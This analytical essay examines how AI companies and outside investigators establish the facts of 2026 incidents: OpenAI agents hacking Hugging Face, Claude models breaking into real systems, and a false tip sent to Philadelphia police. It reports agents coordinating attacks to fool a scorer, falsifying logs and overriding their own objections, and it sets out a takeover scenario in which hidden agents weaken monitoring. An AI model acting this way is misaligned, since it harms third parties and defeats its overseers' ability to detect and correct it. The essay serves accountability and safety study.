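| 21 July | OpenAI | "An unprecedented cyber incident" | The first days of its own investigation |
| 22 July | Kahn and Forlini, and Wallich | A warning shot | The two companies' public statements |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A "warning shot" | Its own records, staff and models |
| 28 August | Cotra, in a personal capacity | A major warning shot, and perhaps the last | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
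| 1 September | Axios | "A warning shot" | The published reports and an interview with Cotra |

OpenAI's statement is the closest to a full declaration, since it covers all three parts. Cotra's statement is the most notable from outside the company. She wrote that the opinions were her own and not those of METR or her fellow investigators, so no outside organisation endorsed the judgement.

She had expected the investigation to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In the essay, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes at length, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, typically a single agent editing a test so that its code would pass. With that cheating as the starting point, she felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant this as a rough measure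 of how far agents' behaviour had moved, not as a 50% chance of takeover.

Cotra argued that another jump of the same size in agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought the most capable agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. In her scenario, they might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed more and more of its work to them. Eventually the agents could control how the company built its next models, and if governments and armies had come to depend on those models, the agents could seize power.

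She thought this might be the last clear warning because the agents had made little effort to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer and could easily have aimed the same effort at human investigators. AI companies might also cover up similar problems in the future.

Her account of the agents' conduct deserves a lot of weight because it rests on evidence that few others have seen. The six-month forecast, however, depends on how fast capabilities improve and whether developers can train the behaviour away, and the transcripts contain little about either. Someone who accepts everything in the investigators' report could still reasonably think that takeover is much further off.

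### What people agree on and what they dispute

It is mostly settled that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and none of the sceptics below denies it. The two companies had traced the attack separately, and when they compared their findings, the same stolen credentials and outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

The investigators covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI's own account is the main source for the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that, on the public evidence, agents could have set up a lasting hidden operation there or copied their own weights to the outside, though he doubted that they had. The two reports seem to conflict on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says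 that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs.

Sceptics mostly dispute the causal finding. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that the models had gone rogue, saying that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, the security writer Cluley (2026) blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test. He quoted the AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who complained that talk of rogue models leaves out OpenAI's decision to remove its cybersecurity blocks and run the test on a connected machine. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that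 he strongly suspected a control failure, and called the claim of a "highly isolated" system "either a cop out or a marketing strategy".

Much of this criticism has held up. OpenAI hadn't extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests, and it now says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test was also partly broken. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given very persistent agents a great deal of time to attempt work that may have been impossible.

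Cools's claim that the models followed instructions is weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A few agents read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to take part, so the instructions can't have required it. The exact prompt would help settle the matter, but OpenAI left it out of its report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

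Poor containment and misaligned behaviour both contributed to the attack. The sceptics are right that the phrase "went rogue" draws attention away from the poor containment, but the behaviour is still dangerous even if those who failed to contain it are to blame. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stressed the behaviour when he told NPR that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a cyber operation.

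People suspected AI companies of self-promotion before the attack, and Kahn and Forlini thought an admission like OpenAI's was also "a subtle brag". Self-promotion may explain why OpenAI's first statement dwelt on "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but it doesn't fit well with what the company did later. OpenAI paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed its next model, Astra, and conceded that it had missed early signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

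Platformer reported a different complaint from some investors, who said the leading companies were talking about slowing down to get rules that would protect their position. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. So some of the people alarmed by the attack already favoured the policy it seemed to support. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, although many of them know the technology better than their critics do.

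Whether the attack was a warning is the least settled of the three judgements. Daniel Gardham, a cybersecurity lecturer quoted in University of Surrey's *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards* (2026), saw a turning point for cybersecurity but no evidence of autonomous malicious intent. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wrote that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguished what the models did from what the surrounding system had allowed. OpenAI seems undecided. Its technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a warning shot for the whole world.

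Other evidence suggests that at least some elements of the attack are common. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Platformer reported that a recent AISI study of hacking skills had found some attempts at cheating in every model tested. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution and that developers should act as if the attack had happened to them. None of these cases is known to have involved hundreds of agents cooperating, so the scale of the Hugging Face attack may still be unusual.

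### What governments said and did

Politicians in Washington proposed laws before they had the facts. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The same day, lawmakers from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes risky actions that its developer didn't intend. Another bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits.

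A week later the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

Trump said he was looking at controls on AI but also told reporters "I don't want to restrict", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. Critics on both sides thought the response was too weak. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon blamed a "too cozy" relationship between AI companies and government staff, and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden called the president "AWOL", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

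Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the breach carried "material national security risks". Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* noted that neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre had yet published anything about it. On 4 September Narayan received a letter, UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking how the government had assessed the attack's implications for its AI safety framework.

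The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies after the attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August 2026). This was the Commission's first regulatory move under the EU's AI law, although the law's reporting duties may not have covered the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

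## Can AI companies declare incidents involving their own models?

The Commission had to question AI companies because those companies hold most of the evidence about what their models do. A company can also search millions of past runs for similar behaviour, which outsiders can't do without its help.

Sometimes only the AI company knows that an incident happened. When Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the two it reached had not noticed. If Anthropic had kept quiet, outside bodies would not have known there was an incident to investigate.

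But a company that holds the records may not have read them. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic at first missed their models' break-outs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, complained that the developers "don't monitor what's happening". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for unassigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable.

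### Reasons to understate an incident, and to overstate it

A company that describes its own incident may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies. They also instructed it to keep its records, according to the newspaper. A member of Congress wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify.

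The cause a company names for an incident also affects its sales. Engineers can correct the wrong settings in a test environment in days, and customers have little to worry about. But if the model itself tends to behave recklessly, customers may already be using it, and the company may have to delay the next model. A company can therefore report every fact accurately and still protect itself by choosing the less damaging explanation.

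Companies can also have motives to raise alarm, since a frightening disclosure can serve as marketing. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Esteban Kolsky thought Anthropic was comparing its talent with OpenAI's. Anthropic's July account did end with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised similar questions about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude defied a fictional version of the company's chief executive to report a safety problem. Researchers had built the scenario to test such behaviour, so it was unclear how much the result could prove.

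Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic also wants governments and companies to agree on a way to slow AI development, and has repeatedly cited its incidents as a reason. Alarming findings help that campaign. Because the company has motives both to understate and to overstate incidents, outsiders can't assume that every incident is somewhat worse than it admits.

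### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people mainly chose targets and approved important steps.

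Only Anthropic could see this pattern across the attackers' requests. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CyberScoop that automated classifiers had picked up suspicious activity and investigators then used Claude to help examine it. They looked at many prompts together because a single request, such as a scan for vulnerabilities, can be innocent.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. It released no code samples, network recordings or indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own networks for the same attacker. It also did not explain how it arrived at the 10 to 20% figure, which might be a share of hours, lines of code or decisions.

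Anthropic left out the method behind its percentage estimate. It may have withheld traces of the attack because it had shared them privately or because publishing attack code could help imitators, but neither reason explains omitting the method. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so its estimate may have missed work they did with other tools.

Anthropic's claim that a group misused Claude is fairly credible, since the company was admitting that its safeguards had failed. Its claim that AI did most of the work deserves more caution, because this was what made the campaign remarkable, it made Claude look powerful, and outsiders had no evidence for it beyond Anthropic's account.

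### Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins

Anthropic didn't look for break-ins by its own models until OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later it began its review and stopped all its hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, and began contacting the affected organisations. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

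Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In each of the three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

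Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

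Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task.) It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking a simulation. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

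The July account itself contained reasons to doubt this diagnosis. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, although in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dropped this objection, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

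### Why Anthropic changed its causal finding

Anthropic revised its diagnosis twice in six weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational failure. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic published a full assessment in which it called the behaviour misaligned. It also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based solely on what Claude had said it believed.

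| Date (2026) | Incidents known | Basis | Causal finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 3 | A week's review of 141,006 runs | Closer to an operational failure than misalignment |
| 31 August | 3 | A preliminary alignment investigation | An operational failure and two alignment problems |
| 9 September | 4 | Experiments on the models and a search of about 481 million transcripts | Misaligned behaviour, which a configuration error exposed |

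By September, Anthropic had run experiments on the models as well as read their transcripts. In one, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from the systems it was probing, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system, so the model was able to recognise one. During the incident, however, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

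Another experiment tested whether the mistaken belief had caused the attack. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs. If the July diagnosis had been right, it should have held back more often when it saw them.

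When Anthropic inserted a line stating that Mythos 5 was dealing with a live host on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route for uploading the package, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. So the model would stop if it was certain of doing real harm, but a high chance of harm wasn't enough to stop it, which is much closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

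The experiments also cast doubt on the most reassuring part of the July account, that the research model decided to stop attacking the target. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in its transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason. The system flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. The reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, which was much the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July.

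### What the fourth incident adds

Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer that had agreed to investigate but had not yet started work.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

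The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. A search that catches half of such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. But one that catches 80% would have about a 41% chance, so this search could still have missed a few others. Using Claude as the reviewer adds to the uncertainty, because Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled a monitor built on another Claude model.

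### How far to trust a company that corrects itself

Anthropic blamed its first diagnosis on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. That is plausible, because the experiments took weeks and the affected organisations needed to know at once. But haste alone should produce errors both for and against the company, and the important errors in July all favoured it. Anthropic missed an incident, excused the models and credited its newest one with good judgement. Its September errors were smaller and overstated the incident. A day after publishing, it corrected the time the package had been online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

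Anthropic used the harsher September finding to argue for slowing AI development, so that finding wasn't purely an admission against interest either. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) pointed out that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from AISI. Anthropic had said in July that it was talking to METR, so it hadn't invented the review in response to that report, though the timing may have been convenient.

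The most believable part of the September assessment is an admission about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company trained two versions, one of them with exercises that taught it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks this was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. The admission embarrasses Anthropic, gives competitors and regulators specific information, and doesn't make Claude look powerful.

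Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least one of the four cases. But they can't rerun Mythos 5 without Anthropic's help, so they can't repeat the experiments that changed the diagnosis.

At the end of the assessment, Anthropic called its incidents, and others from that summer, "valuable warning shots". Its declaration therefore had all three parts, as OpenAI's had two weeks earlier. Its warning rested mostly on the general argument that misalignment will be able to do more harm as models become more capable. People can make that argument without seeing any transcripts. Anthropic's private evidence was mixed. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to report that its newer models behave better,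 but it cautioned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

A company's first account of an incident can be reliable about what happened but unreliable about why. Anthropic would have done better in July to publish the facts and say that it didn't yet know whether the models were misaligned. It promised to update its account, but first diagnoses spread faster than corrections. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, still listed misconfigured test environments as the only cause, a day after Anthropic had added the two alignment problems to its account.

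### When someone else holds part of the evidence

Outsiders can check a company's account more easily when an incident leaves traces elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites. It had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

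One organisation, the Philadelphia Police Department, identified itself and said that Claude had sent a false tip to its website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

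Claude sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They hadn't known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, but then found it in their own records and confirmed that it had gone to spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police's confirmation gave the public a second source for the basic facts.

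Anthropic and the police disagreed about how serious the tip was. Anthropic said that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The police replied that their safeguards had limited the harm, but that this didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a murder. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Anthropic was comparing the tip with the hacking of companies, while the police were thinking of investigators and grieving families. But if only Anthropic had spoken, its description would have determined how serious the public thought the incident was.

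The false tip is consistent with Anthropic's September search, which had ruled out only incidents as severe as the four break-ins. But a company that looks for hacking may overlook other kinds of incidents, such as lying.

Other developers' accounts can also serve as a check. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models, told to hack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one with the same name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed the model to reach the internet, and Anthropic blamed the same misconfiguration for its own incidents. Irregular said it had resolved the problem. The two developers' accounts support each other on how the models reached the internet. But both developers had an interest in blaming a contractor, and internet access doesn't explain why a model attacked what it found. In September Google confirmed that its models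 had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that three companies were involved.

These admissions all came after OpenAI's, although one of Anthropic's incidents dated from January. The industry's earlier silence was therefore poor evidence that its models were behaving well. Outside testers can also disclose incidents, as AISI did in August when it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

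### Staff who talk to outsiders

Employees sometimes know about an incident before their company decides what to say about it. They can tell investigators which records exist, correct a misleading summary and explain why colleagues ignored an alert, but the company controls their jobs.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to several of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

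Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

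OpenAI, however, said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust, but didn't describe what the researchers had shared.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A developer has good reasons to restrict some information, and someone who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI has a clear interest in controlling what investigators hear about its failures, and it hasn't published the evidence others would need to judge the dismissals.

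The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders may answer the next investigator's questions narrowly, or refer them to a lawyer. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but few people want to risk their careers to find out whether theirs are covered. Anthropic's agreement with METR explicitly permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. If every developer put such permission in writing before an incident, staff would know what they could say, and a company would find it harder to punish them for saying it.

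## Can outside investigators and academics establish what happened?

Permission to talk helps only if someone independent can ask questions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor. Their investigation is the best test so far of how much outsiders can verify when given access.

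### What OpenAI agreed to

The agreement, reached on 29 July, allowed two days on OpenAI's premises and listed seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had just proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, although the answer could shift some blame from the models to the test.

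METR had also proposed three questions that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Judging whether an incident is a warning shot depends mostly on questions like these. Wijk and colleagues could therefore establish many of the facts and some of the causes, but Cotra had to give her view of the danger separately, as a private individual. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies.

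OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the internal file service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The period excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the week in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

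METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

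### Checking that the evidence was complete

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this selection was limited, and OpenAI invited them back, so the planned two days became six. On the last visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule. It included every ExploitGym run by the two main models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board. In total they had about 1,300 transcripts.

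They then checked for missing data by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they could see slightly more than 90% of agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

This is a good check on which transcripts a company chose to share. If OpenAI had held back a batch of embarrassing transcripts, the board would have contained many messages with no known author. The check isn't perfect, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, and the investigators could only request data, not search OpenAI's systems. But to deceive them, OpenAI would have had to alter both datasets consistently, and Hugging Face held its own records of the attack.

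The extra visits also corrected a misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board. The investigators had first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent that had sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public might never have learned how much one agent had organised the others.

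### What the investigators couldn't test

The investigators couldn't query OpenAI's unreleased model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of restart experiment that later changed Anthropic's diagnosis of Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could report the reasons agents wrote down but couldn't test whether those reasons had caused the behaviour.

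The agents may have accepted assignments from strangers on a message board as a side effect of their training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Examining this explanation was outside the investigation's scope.

The agents had also altered some of the records.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read in six days, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

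Sol could also be too forgiving. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

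The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that it understated the agents' deception or overstated their coordination, so its errors could have made the attack look milder or more alarming. A model from another company could have provided a second reading, if OpenAI had been willing to give it confidential transcripts.

These problems affect some findings more than others. Hugging Face's records confirm that the attack happened, and the messages on the board show that agents cooperated. The claim that the agents mainly wanted to fool the scorer depends more on Sol's reading of their reasoning, although the investigators also found agents stating this motive.

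### Was the investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of misaligned AI. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth, and it supplied more data when they asked. The praise was reasonable, since most outsiders have to work from a company's blog post.

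Critics objected that an investigation isn't truly independent if it needs the company's permission. OpenAI could have refused the third visit, when the investigators received most of their transcripts, and it need not invite anyone after the next incident. The investigators conceded part of this criticism. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and they knew their report might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders. They acknowledged that these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions.

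The published report gives little sign that the investigators went easy on OpenAI. It contradicted the company's account of the agents' motive and made the attack look more alarming. Dependence on a company probably affects which questions investigators agree not to ask more than it affects what they conclude. These investigators openly listed the questions they had agreed not to ask, so readers at least know what is missing.

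METR had made a similar bargain earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see private evidence about whether AI agents could escape their control. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably allowed a company to withdraw without a public announcement. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships had influenced this choice. The option may have persuaded companies to join, but if the company with the worst results leaves unnoticed, the remaining companies will make the industry look safer than it is.

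All four stayed, however, and the results were unflattering. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts METR's conclusion that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents pursue goals of their own, such as acquiring more computing power. David Rein, whom METR had placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found that agents had very broad permissions and that some cloud jobs weren't monitored. He also found that the models were too bad at important parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

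METR published this in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. One such warning isn't a track record, but it counts in METR's favour. According to The Decoder, the report also covered dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR was therefore already better placed than any single company to judge whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, but its agreement with OpenAI didn't include making that judgment.

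### Money, friendships and prior beliefs

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, although several have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering. Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, which addresses the concern about this investigation but not about any later one at OpenAI. Curi also noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. People in the industry responded that AI research has always been a small world and that former company staff are well suited to evaluating models.

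Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no. He quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants have to meet a legal standard of independence when they audit a company, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if the same standard applied to it. The comparison is fair, but people who can investigate a thousand cooperating AI agents are scarce, unlike qualified accountants, and a strict rule applied today might leave nobody competent to do the work.

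Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members have long worried about AI catastrophe. All three investigators work for organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. So they face suspicion of both protecting AI companies and exaggerating the threat from AI.

These two biases don't necessarily cancel out. OpenAI had reason to prefer an investigation that left out its safeguards, and researchers who worry about misaligned AI would be most interested in how the agents behaved, so the agreed scope suited both. The report therefore contained little information for sceptics who thought the attack was mainly a failure of containment. A fourth investigator who had publicly taken that view might have pushed for the investigation to cover the safeguards. If that person had then agreed with the other three about the agents' behaviour, the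 finding would have been more persuasive.

### Wider access at Anthropic

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins is more generous. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would help it look for a wider pattern. The agreement was useful even before METR started work, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing those transcripts.

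METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic described the agreement on 9 September, and eight weeks from that date would have ended in early November, but METR may have started later or needed an extension. For now, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account for most of the diagnosis.

Another project at Anthropic suggests what to expect from an outside investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment apart from free tokens.

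This access allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. A private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

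The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Free tokens and friendships evidently didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its claim that this kind of risk was very low.

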